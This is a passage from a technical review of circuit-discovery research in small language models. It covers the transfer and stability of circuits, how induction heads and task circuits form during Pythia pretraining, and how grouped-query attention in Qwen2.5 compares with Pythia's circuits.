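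Circuits made of edges look more specific than circuits made of whole components. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) studied models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and found similar edge circuits for a calculation in digits and the same calculation in words. The circuit was different when the model spelled out the expression without calculating it. They conclude that language and arithmetic have largely separate circuits. This is compatible with Li and Subramani's result, because two tasks can use the same MLP layers but connect them differently. The two studies also used different tests. Kisako and colleagues kept one task's circuit and tested whether it could perform another task, while Li and Subramani removed the circuit and measured the damage.

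Among these studies, the best evidence on specificity in a model below a billion parameters comes from Rai and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small. Circuits for continuing repeated sequences had high faithfulness on that task but close to none on almost all IOI prompts, and IOI circuits showed the reverse.

### Transfer between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether a single task can involve several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two people or three in IOI), the syntax (active or passive) or the domain (names or single letters). For each variant they used EAP-IG to find a circuit from 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. The measure was

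shortfall = faithfulness of the second variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the first variant's circuit,

with both circuits running on the second variant's prompts. A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than the sampling noise. The models were GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Pairs | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither | GPT-2 small alone (both / one / neither) |
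|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 0 / 6 / 1 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 | not tested |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | not tested |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 | 3 / 6 / 1 |

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%). This result mostly reflects entity binding in two large models, since that task accounted for 101 of the pairs, while GPT-2 small accounted for ten. The failures vary in size because any shortfall larger than the noise counts as a failure. In one of the largest, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

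A circuit can transfer in only one direction even if both tasks use the same mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two failed on sums of three. The longer sum may need everything the shorter one needs and more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms. Four of these are IOI pairs, including one in GPT-2 small.

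To address this, Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by their edge scores and then finding a circuit for each group. In all seven of these pairs, the grouping mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### Phantom specialization

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt in their copying task contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. All the words in a prompt were about equally common in Pythia's training text. The researchers drew three fresh samples for each of four frequency bands and a mixed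 control condition, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. They found the circuits with ACDC, which tests edges one by one and removes those that barely affect the model's output.

All 75 circuits beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This test is easy to pass, since the random edges did not have to form a path from input to output. Removing any of the circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, which is stronger evidence.

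At first the circuits seemed to specialise by frequency. In the four larger models, rarer words gave larger circuits, and in all five models two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (0.446 against 0.430 in the 410-million model). If this specialisation were real, the edges found only with rare words should mainly help with rare words. To find out, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and compared the gains in accuracy:

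transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In the 410-million model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.450 on their own condition and by 0.434 on the others, an efficiency of 96%. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute. In their explanation, the model has several routes for the same computation, and small differences in the data can change which ones the search keeps.

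They also copied the model's internal state at the last position from one prompt into another, using pairs from the same band and from different bands. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference.

This null result could come from a test that is too insensitive to find a difference. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the network had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one it had memorised. Six networks learned both rules and, according to separate ablations, used different components for each. In these networks, transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06, so the method can detect a clear separation. It might still miss a subtle one, such as two mechanisms that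 use the same edges at different token positions. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave efficiencies of 94% to 99% across the matched frequency bands.

The repeated samples directly test whether the circuits are stable. In the 70-million-parameter model, 68% to 73% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, but in the 1.4-billion-parameter model only 21% to 27% did. However, a circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another sample's test prompts as on its own. The mechanism may therefore be stable even when the edges are not, but one search is not enough to identify the dependable edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe circuits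 from EAP-IG and similar methods as highly stable across samples. Their software records scores for components or neurons instead of edges, and circuits made of whole components probably vary less.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a separate problem with many published faithfulness scores. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those that the search rejected. This looser rule raised the core circuit's accuracy by 0.22 in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.85 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. An incomplete circuit can therefore look complete when the rejected connections supply much of its accuracy.

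### One mechanism or several

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest because they varied different things. Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the grammar and the kind of label, any of which could change the computation a prompt requires. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the template fixed and changed only its words. The results agree where the tasks are nearly the same. Rai and colleagues' repeated-sequence variants are also a copying task, and all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

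The choice of measure accounts for some of the remaining difference. Rai and colleagues used the logit difference, which registers any loss of confidence, while Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often the right word came first. A circuit can lose much of its logit difference before the top word changes, so some of the Pythia results might also count as failures if measured by logit difference. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits from more common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Rai and colleagues' circuits all had 5% of the edges, so size cannot explain their one-way results, but a harder variant may still need more of the same mechanism.

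None of this accounts for the IOI pairs that failed in both directions. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that different IOI templates produce systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Franco and colleagues did not test whether those circuits could replace one another, and Rai and colleagues estimated their noise by resampling test prompts, not by repeating the search. The most likely interpretation is that small models copy repeated sequences with one mechanism and may handle IOI with more than one, though the evidence for the IOI claim is thin. Running the IOI variants through repeated searches and the transfer-efficiency test would largely settle whether IOI involves more than one mechanism.

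### Several explanations for the same behaviour

A more basic objection is that the data may never determine a single circuit. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense and found that they are not. Their networks, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as small MLPs trained on Boolean functions, were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's internal computation perfectly under intervention, and one algorithm could match several parts of the network equally well.

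The Pythia results partly answer the objection. They confirm that many circuits fit in real language models as well as toy ones, but they also show that these circuits can be interchangeable versions of one mechanism with a stable core. In that case, researchers can still speak of a single mechanism even though there is no single circuit. The results don't address the other half of the objection, that one circuit may allow several interpretations. To choose between interpretations, researchers need experiments whose results would differ depending on which interpretation is right. Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment on the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, separating the effect of the repeated name's position from that of its identity. This kind of experiment can rule out only interpretations that someone has already thought of.

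### Statistical tests

Most papers report a faithfulness score and leave readers to decide whether it is high enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) instead sets out formal hypotheses that data can reject. It tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal, with no unnecessary parts. The paper applied these tests to six circuits from the literature. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

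The synthetic circuits show that a circuit can pass these tests, so a failure is informative. But the ideals may be too strict for a trained network. GPT-2 small's backup name movers contribute little until other heads fail, so an IOI circuit that includes them looks larger than necessary, while one that omits them misses part of how the model behaves when damaged. Failing on minimality is also less serious than failing to preserve the behaviour, since it may only mean that the circuit has a few superfluous parts.

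The results of such tests still depend on how the experimenter removes components. Seth and colleagues note that changing the replacement value can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. A test is therefore worth repeating with another value, as Li and Subramani did. In their component circuits, the accuracy losses from zero and average replacement had a correlation of 0.97.

### Untrained models

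If ordinary training creates a circuit, the same search should find nothing comparable in a network with random weights. No study appears to have reported this control for a language model's task circuits. The control is difficult to score because an untrained model cannot do the task. The denominator of the faithfulness formula would be close to zero, so even a meaningless circuit could get an extreme score.

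There is some reason to think that random-model controls matter. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze a transformer's random inner layers and trained only the embeddings. These networks learned decimal addition, modular arithmetic, parenthesis balancing and recall of items from the context. Some of what looks like a learned circuit could therefore be structure that was present before training. However, the embeddings still had to be trained on the task itself to use that structure, and the result does not show that ordinary next-token training would produce the same solution. One of these networks would be a useful control for a circuit search because, unlike a fully random model, it can do the task.

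The closest direct comparison is of features rather than circuits, in models with well over a billion parameters. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applied the same feature-finding procedure to trained models and untrained versions of them. None of 175 features reached the threshold for discovery in the untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B. In untrained Mistral 7B, 11 did, probably because similarities between random token vectors persist through random layers. A search without predefined features found one candidate across the three untrained models, and the tokens it responded to had nothing in common. Each model had only one random initialisation, so it is unknown how much these results would vary between initialisations.

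## How circuits form and change during pretraining

A checkpoint from the start of training partly makes up for the missing random-model control, because it is the same network before it has learned anything. Later checkpoints show when a circuit appears and whether it lasts. Most studies of this kind use Pythia. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens and the last step, 143,000, after about 300 billion.

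### The induction-head transition

Olsson and colleagues reported the best-known event of this kind in 2022. Over a short stretch early in training, induction heads appeared in their models, in-context learning improved suddenly, and the loss curve showed a bump. One way to measure in-context learning is

gain = surprisal of the 500th token given 50 earlier tokens − surprisal of the same token given 400

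where surprisal is the loss on that one token. A model that makes no use of distant context has a gain of zero. The transition showed that next-token prediction alone can produce a specific mechanism quite abruptly, at the same time as a change in behaviour that anyone can measure from outside.

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) places this transition at about 2.5 billion tokens. In its Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, answers to benchmark questions stopped being random at nearly the same point.

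Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed individual heads through training in three larger models, including Pythia 1B. The test sequences consist of random tokens with the pattern A B … A, and each head gets a score:

selectivity = attention to B / baseline attention to any other position

The head that became Pythia 1B's most selective induction head scored 1.0 after 2 million tokens, meaning it had no preference for B. Its score rose to 3.9 after 1.1 billion tokens and 172 after 6.3 billion. At least for this head, the behaviour was absent from the untrained network.

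The head's output had started to change earlier. Xu also measured how many independent directions each head's output covers across the test sequences. For this head, the number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head still did not attend to B. Its output was probably already varying with the content of the text, but the measure also rises in heads that later do other jobs, so it is not a way to predict which heads will become induction heads.

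### Four task circuits in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues followed whole task circuits in the same way. Their tasks were IOI, comparing two years, subject-verb agreement, and a pronoun task in which the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". They tested behaviour in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In models up to 2.8 billion, they also searched for a circuit at each checkpoint, using EAP-IG and their 80% threshold.

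Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and the ability to compare years followed immediately. Successor heads appeared at about the same time. Name movers and copy-suppression heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. In Pythia they help with IOI because they mostly lower the score of the wrong name.

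Larger models did not learn these tasks much sooner. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as Pythia-160M. All the models except Pythia-70M ended with about the same performance. Tigges and colleagues suggest that learning speed has a ceiling because the necessary heads do not form faster in larger models.

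The agreement between sizes is only approximate. After step 1,000, Pythia's developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so only about four checkpoints fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens. A difference of a billion tokens between two models could easily go unnoticed.

The Pythia results are still the best evidence that small models form task circuits through ordinary training. Pythia's training text contained no examples written to teach IOI, yet the 160- and 410-million-parameter models both developed the heads and the ability at about the same time. Circuits from the earliest checkpoints provide little evidence because, as Tigges and colleagues note, a circuit is generally not meaningful while the model still performs the task poorly. The behaviour of individual heads is more useful at that stage.

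### A stable algorithm with changing heads

The attention heads that perform a function early in training often differ from those that perform it at the end. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost that role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it up. Task performance stayed steady throughout. The model may compensate as GPT-2 small does when its backup name movers take over, though Tigges and colleagues did not test this.

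They did test whether the algorithm changes along with the heads. They first worked out how Pythia-160M does IOI at the end of training. It follows much the same three steps as GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name to scoring the two candidates, but copy-suppression heads help the name movers in the last step. At each earlier checkpoint, they identified the heads of each type again and calculated, for each of the three steps,

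share = effect of ablating the identified heads / effect of ablating all heads that could act at that step

The share of the work done by known types of heads stayed roughly level from the time the circuit formed, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This suggests that heads of some unknown type did not take over part of the work. The share was above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads and generally above 50% for the other steps. The larger models also used duplicate-token heads, which Pythia-160M did not.

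The evidence for a stable algorithm is good, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms, because a share of 50% means that half of the effect at that step comes from heads nobody has classified.

The full set of components in each circuit was less stable, especially in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and the pronoun circuits changed considerably even late in training. Some of this may be noise from the search, since repeated searches on one fully trained Pythia model return different edges. The handovers in Pythia-160M are more convincing because the evidence for them is what each head does, not whether a search selected it.

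Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.60 for the pronoun task to 0.90 for comparing years. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models spread the same role over more heads, so extra size did not make each head more specialised.

### Early identification and later turnover

Xu studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, all at or above the one-billion-parameter cut-off. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu sampled about ten checkpoints of each model (the paper also gives eight for OLMoE) and counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity was at least 50.

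By this test, about two-thirds of the final circuit was in place after 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B (2% of its training), 10 billion in OLMo (0.3%) and 41 billion in OLMoE (0.8%). The two-thirds figure is imprecise because the final circuits have only three or four heads, and it means that two heads out of three had appeared.

Yet the circuit that first formed had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final one. The two results are compatible because they count different things. The first is recall, the share of the final heads that had already appeared. The Jaccard index also counts early heads that later dropped out. Pythia 1B's figures fit a case with five heads at first, three at the end, and two in both:

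recall = 2 / 3 = 67%

Jaccard = 2 / (5 + 3 − 2) = 2 / 6 = 0.33

An early checkpoint would therefore contain most of the heads that matter later, along with some that do not last, and selectivity scores would not distinguish the two groups. Two of OLMoE's early heads had selectivities above 150 but ended at 3 or below. The low overlap in OLMo has a different explanation, since Xu found that heads joined late but none dropped out.

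Three heads in Pythia 1B left the induction circuit after losing the attention pattern, but one head in OLMoE stayed. When Pythia 1B's circuit first formed, ablating the three heads cut accuracy on the random-token patterns by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, all three had become attention sinks, and ablating them did no harm. In OLMoE, the head's selectivity fell from 156 to 1, but ablating it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points when the model's total accuracy was only about 5%. This head had switched to attending to the earlier A instead of the B after it. Xu argues that finding the earlier occurrence is a step in the same mechanism, so the head's role had changed within the circuit. Xu saw this only in OLMoE, but it shows that a search based on one attention pattern can miss heads that the task depends on.

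The ablation figures do not entirely support Xu's conclusion that the induction ability is stable while the heads behind it change. Ablation lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 10.2 points when the circuit formed, so the model must have been getting at least 10.2% of the patterns right at that point. The finished model gets about 4% right. OLMoE's accuracy also fell during training. Induction on random tokens evidently weakened in both models, although induction on repeated phrases in ordinary text may not have.

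The main evidence of turnover in small models comes from the handovers in Pythia-160M. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu describes a 124-million-parameter model that kept the same five induction heads when training switched from one web corpus to another. But training on the second corpus lasted only about half a billion tokens, while the name mover in Pythia-160M kept its role for more than 20 billion.

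### When attention sinks appear

Attention sinks develop on a different schedule. Xu counted a head as a sink if its strongest preference was for the first token, with a selectivity of at least 30. The table gives the number of training tokens at the first sampled checkpoint to reach each level.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion (earliest available checkpoint) |
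| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| End of training | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |

Xu describes the gap between induction and sinks in the two OLMo models as 10- to 20-fold, but this depends on counting sinks as formed only when they make up 50% of heads. In OLMoE, 10% of heads were sinks after 41 billion tokens, only twice the token count at the induction milestone. The order is clearer in OLMo, which had no sinks after 52 billion tokens. Sinks made up 7% of its heads after 117 billion tokens and 70% at the next sampled checkpoint, after 264 billion. In Pythia 1B, no checkpoints were sampled between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so either induction or sinks could have come first.

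No head in the first two layers became a sink in any model. Sinks appeared first in the middle layers and spread outward, and once a head had become a sink, it stayed one. This also held under a stricter threshold in Pythia 1B, where the number of sinks rose from 7 to 63 and no head stopped being one. Turnover therefore seems to affect heads with specialised functions but not sinks.

It is unclear why OLMo's sinks appeared so suddenly. Xu lists both OLMo models as trained on the same web corpus and attributes the difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design. But each model was trained only once, so we can't tell how much the timing would vary by chance.

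### Variation between random seeds

Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each copy had different starting weights and a different order of training documents. Learning progressed similarly in nearly all of them. The two clear exceptions were 410-million-parameter runs in which the loss suddenly spiked and accuracy fell.

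The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors to predict properties such as parts of speech and named entities. The classifiers' scores began to improve around pretraining step 1,000 and were close to their final values by step 10,000, at every model size and with little difference between seeds. This shows when the information became available in the vectors, but a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

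Copies with similar accuracy still gave different answers. Their agreement with the original run, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early peak arose because all the copies chose the same wrong answers at first.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full output probabilities of five copies at each size. The distance between two copies p and q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

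KL = Σ p(token) · log [ p(token) / q(token) ]

averaged over many contexts. Until about step 16, every copy treated all tokens as roughly equally likely. By step 256 the copies had learned how common each token is and were very similar. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, although the loss of each one kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest did not, and they finished about as far apart as they had started. Copies agreed best on frequent tokens and function words such as "the", and least on rare tokens and content words.

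Neither study looked for circuits in the different copies. Comparing two copies' answers can't establish whether they use the same circuit, so the results show only that copies of very small models differ more in behaviour.

Xu compared heads across six copies of a 51-million-parameter model. The copies were trained on simple stories plus an added task, recalling a code word from earlier in the text, so the result may not apply to ordinary pretraining. In one copy, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In another, the method identified heads in the last two of the eight layers. This difference in layers is informative, but head numbers within a layer can't be meaningfully compared across copies because those heads are interchangeable before training.

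The paper is inconsistent about how separate these circuits are. Xu writes in a figure caption that one copy's heads have no effect in another copy, but reports in the text that ablating the first copy's four heads in the second copy lowered accuracy from 53% to 25%, slightly more than ablating the second copy's own set did. Xu concludes that both copies use these four heads. But the control for the second copy used only heads from the last two layers, so ablating any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy as much.

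### Why very small models settle late

Pythia-70M departs from the pattern in Tigges and colleagues' results. It never learned IOI, ended below the other models, and got worse at subject-verb agreement toward the end of training. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues found working copying circuits in the finished model.

The late decline is common at this scale. In van der Wal and colleagues' runs, benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except 410 million parameters. One explanation, which they take from earlier work, is that a small model's internal vectors have too few dimensions to separate all the tokens in a large vocabulary.

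*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compared each layer's activations during training with its activations at the end, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. After 20% of training, the average score for Pythia-2.8B was 0.8 in MLP layers and 0.7 in attention layers. For the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, it was about 0.5. Early layers stabilized first at every size, but in the small models the later layers reached their final state only near the end of training.

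They then measured how much of the available space each layer uses when it writes to the residual stream. The singular values of the layer's output matrix give the strength of each independent direction. If p(k) is the share of the total that belongs to direction k, then

effective rank = exp( −Σ p(k) · log p(k) )

Dividing this by the number of available dimensions gives a proportion that can be compared across model sizes. Layers with a higher proportion generally settled earlier. For attention layers, the correlation was 1.00 in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.73 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The 1.00 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the smallest model has only six layers and the researchers reduced each measure to a yes or no. For MLP layers, the correlation was strong only in the 70-million-parameter model.

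Diehl Martinez and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. A low effective rank could make a layer settle later, or a layer that is still changing could have a low rank for some other reason. The late settling fits the erratic circuits that Tigges and colleagues saw in the two smallest models. It also makes a circuit found in the final checkpoint of a very small model less dependable, since a few thousand more training steps might have changed it.

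### Timing and cause

Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of Pythia's training, induction heads form, benchmark answers stop being random, and copies trained with different seeds stop diverging. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, also peaks at about this time after a planned warm-up. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help to stabilise training, because the copies start to become more alike just as in-context learning improves. But the timing also fits an effect of the warm-up, and they warn that the warm-up may distort what they see in these early steps.

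The similar timing across model sizes also has more than one possible explanation. Tigges and colleagues link it to a theory that models learn tasks in order of how often the training text requires them. This is plausible, but the Pythia models also share a batch size and a warm-up period, which could have the same effect. The runs with different seeds make it unlikely that the exact order of the documents is responsible, but these runs all used the same corpus and training settings.

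Ablation at a checkpoint provides causal evidence about what the model relies on at that point in training, but not about what made the heads form. To find out what made them form, researchers need to retrain the model with one thing changed, as they have done in experiments that make induction heads form earlier or later.

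## Comparing model families of similar size

Tigges and colleagues found much the same IOI algorithm in Pythia models of many sizes, but those models share a corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. To learn whether small models in general form the same circuits, researchers have to compare families. Since the numbering of attention heads does not correspond between models, they compare which types of head matter, what algorithm those heads carry out together, and how many parts of the network the task depends on.

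Among models with fewer than a billion parameters, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M match most closely. OpenAI and EleutherAI trained them on different text, yet both models perform indirect object identification (IOI) in much the same three steps. Both also use standard multi-head attention. Many newer families, including Qwen2.5, use grouped-query attention, which may affect where in the network a task is performed.

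### Shared keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. A model that is generating text has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, which becomes expensive in long texts. Grouped-query attention, which Ainslie and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces this cost by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. With h query heads and n key-value heads in a layer, query head i computes

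output(i) = softmax( Q(i) · K(g)ᵀ / √d ) · V(g), with g = ⌊i/r⌋ and r = h/n

where d is the length of each key vector and g is the number of the shared key-value head. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 14 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer, so r is 7. Query heads 0 to 6 share one set of keys and values, and heads 7 to 13 share the other. Each head still has its own queries, so heads in the same group can attend to different tokens.

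In grouped-query attention, a shared key-value head could be a bottleneck because removing it disables every query head in its group, even if the model learned the task exactly as a model with standard attention would. Sharing could also change what the model learns, so that training confines a task to fewer parts of the model. An experiment has to separate these two effects before it can show that grouped-query attention produces more concentrated circuits.

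### Pythia and Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were IOI, continuing a pattern of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The last three columns of the table give the number of heads removed.

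| Model | IOI logit difference before ablation | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 5 | More than 20 (no measurable ability) | 135 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual-recall figures are for facts that all three models in a family could recall. In the two models below a billion parameters, it took five ablations to cause 80% damage on IOI in Pythia-160M and one in Qwen2.5-0.5B. That ablation moved Qwen's logit difference from 0.39 to −0.15, so the wrong name then had a higher logit than the correct one. Pythia-160M had no measurable induction ability, while Qwen2.5-0.5B lost its induction ability after two ablations.

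These two models are a poor match in size, since the Qwen model has about three times as many parameters. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are much closer, although both are above the one-billion cut-off. Their counts were 2 and 1 for IOI, 22 and 6 for induction, and 50 and 1 for factual recall. Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than parameter count.

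### What one ablation removes

The counts measure different things in the two families. An ablation in Pythia removes one attention head, while an ablation in Qwen removes a key-value head and all the query heads in its group. Each group has seven query heads in the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter models and six in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In Venkatesh's lists of the five most important IOI heads, all five heads for each Qwen model belong to the same group, as we would expect if the same ablation were listed five times.

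Pythia's IOI circuits are no longer clearly more spread out than Qwen's when measured by the number of query heads. The ablations removed five heads from Pythia-160M and seven from Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the matched pair near 1.5 billion parameters, they removed two from Pythia and six from Qwen. The Qwen figures are upper limits, because each ablation removed a whole group of heads and perhaps only one of them mattered. Experimenters could check this by zeroing the output of each query head separately, which is possible with grouped-query attention.

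The induction result is also uncertain. The six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could have removed between six and 36 query heads, depending on how many groups they covered, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Only the gap in factual recall is too large for the difference in units to explain, with 50 ablations in Pythia-1.4B and a single group of six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Bottlenecks in the first layer

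That group is in layer 0, where the model does its earliest processing of the input, and it is also the most damaging group for IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen2.5-7B, too, a single layer-0 group is the most damaging for both tasks. Choosing between two names in a sentence has little in common with recalling the capital of France, so the group that both tasks depend on looks more like a general-purpose component than a circuit for either task.

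As a control for IOI, Venkatesh removed a randomly chosen head from a middle layer, which did no damage. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablations in other layers even improved accuracy. These controls show that layer 0 is important, but not that the chosen heads matter more than other heads in the same layer.

Removing heads from early layers can greatly reduce accuracy even when the heads are chosen at random. Xu tested this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE by drawing, for each group of chosen heads, ten random sets of the same size from the same layers. On the task of naming the next item in a series, the five chosen heads in OLMo were all in layer 0, and removing them lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, to zero. Removing five random layer-0 heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average. In Pythia 1B, where some of the chosen heads were also in early layers, the effect of removing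 the random sets ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. When the chosen heads came from later layers, as they did in Pythia 1B for the task of comparing two years, removing the random sets had no effect.

Layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B has two key-value heads, so a fair control would take only one more ablation. If removing the other head did as much damage, the original result would show only that the model needs its first attention layer. Venkatesh is also unclear about how much was removed. In the text, Venkatesh reports that factual accuracy fell to 1.7% after removing a single key-value head, but a table caption gives the same figure for removing every attention head in layer 0.

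This objection largely doesn't apply to Qwen2.5-0.5B, since its main IOI group is in layer 23, the last layer, and its top head for factual recall is in layer 4. However, Venkatesh's figures for factual recall in this model conflict. The table lists one ablation as enough to cause 80% damage, while the text gives both one and eight. Eight seems more likely. Removing all the heads in layers 0 and 4 together reduced accuracy from 54% (267 of 493 facts) to 12.7%, a relative loss of about 77%, so removing one group of heads could hardly have caused a loss of 80%.

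Venkatesh also describes a sudden "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where the bottleneck moves to layer 0. This is at most a pattern worth checking, because there are only three Qwen models and the result for the smallest is uncertain.

### Weak baselines and unequal prompts

The logit differences in the table are surprisingly low. Pythia-160M's logit difference of 0.29 means the right name is only about 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one. Xu measured a logit difference of 4.00 in Pythia 1B, which makes the right name about 55 times as probable. Tigges and colleagues found that all the Pythia models above 70 million parameters ended with about the same IOI performance. The low values therefore probably come from Venkatesh's sentences or code, not from the models. They also make the damage figures sensitive to small changes, because a fall of only 0.23 in Pythia-160M's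 logit difference counts as 80% damage.

The induction result for Pythia-160M is even stranger. On average, the model assigned the right token about 1/2,000 of the probability expected from random guessing. Yet its best head apparently put 67% of its attention on the right position, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found working copying circuits in the same model. Their prompts repeated five words before the target, while Venkatesh's repeated only one token, which is weaker evidence of a repeating pattern. This could explain why the model failed to copy, but not why it scored so far below chance. It is safer to conclude that Pythia-160M fails this version of the test than that it has no induction circuit.

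For factual recall, the Pythia models were prompted to complete a sentence and the Qwen models to answer a question, a format that may well have been common in Qwen's training data. Venkatesh also reports that Qwen's circuits stayed the same between two sets of facts, those that a given model knew and the easier ones that its whole family knew, while Pythia's changed. But the two sets were much more alike for Qwen. The shared facts made up 70% to 86% of what each Qwen model knew, compared with 32% for Pythia-1.4B and 24% for Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-160M, where they made up 92%, the count was 135 for both sets. This overlap alone may explain the apparent stability of grouped-query attention.

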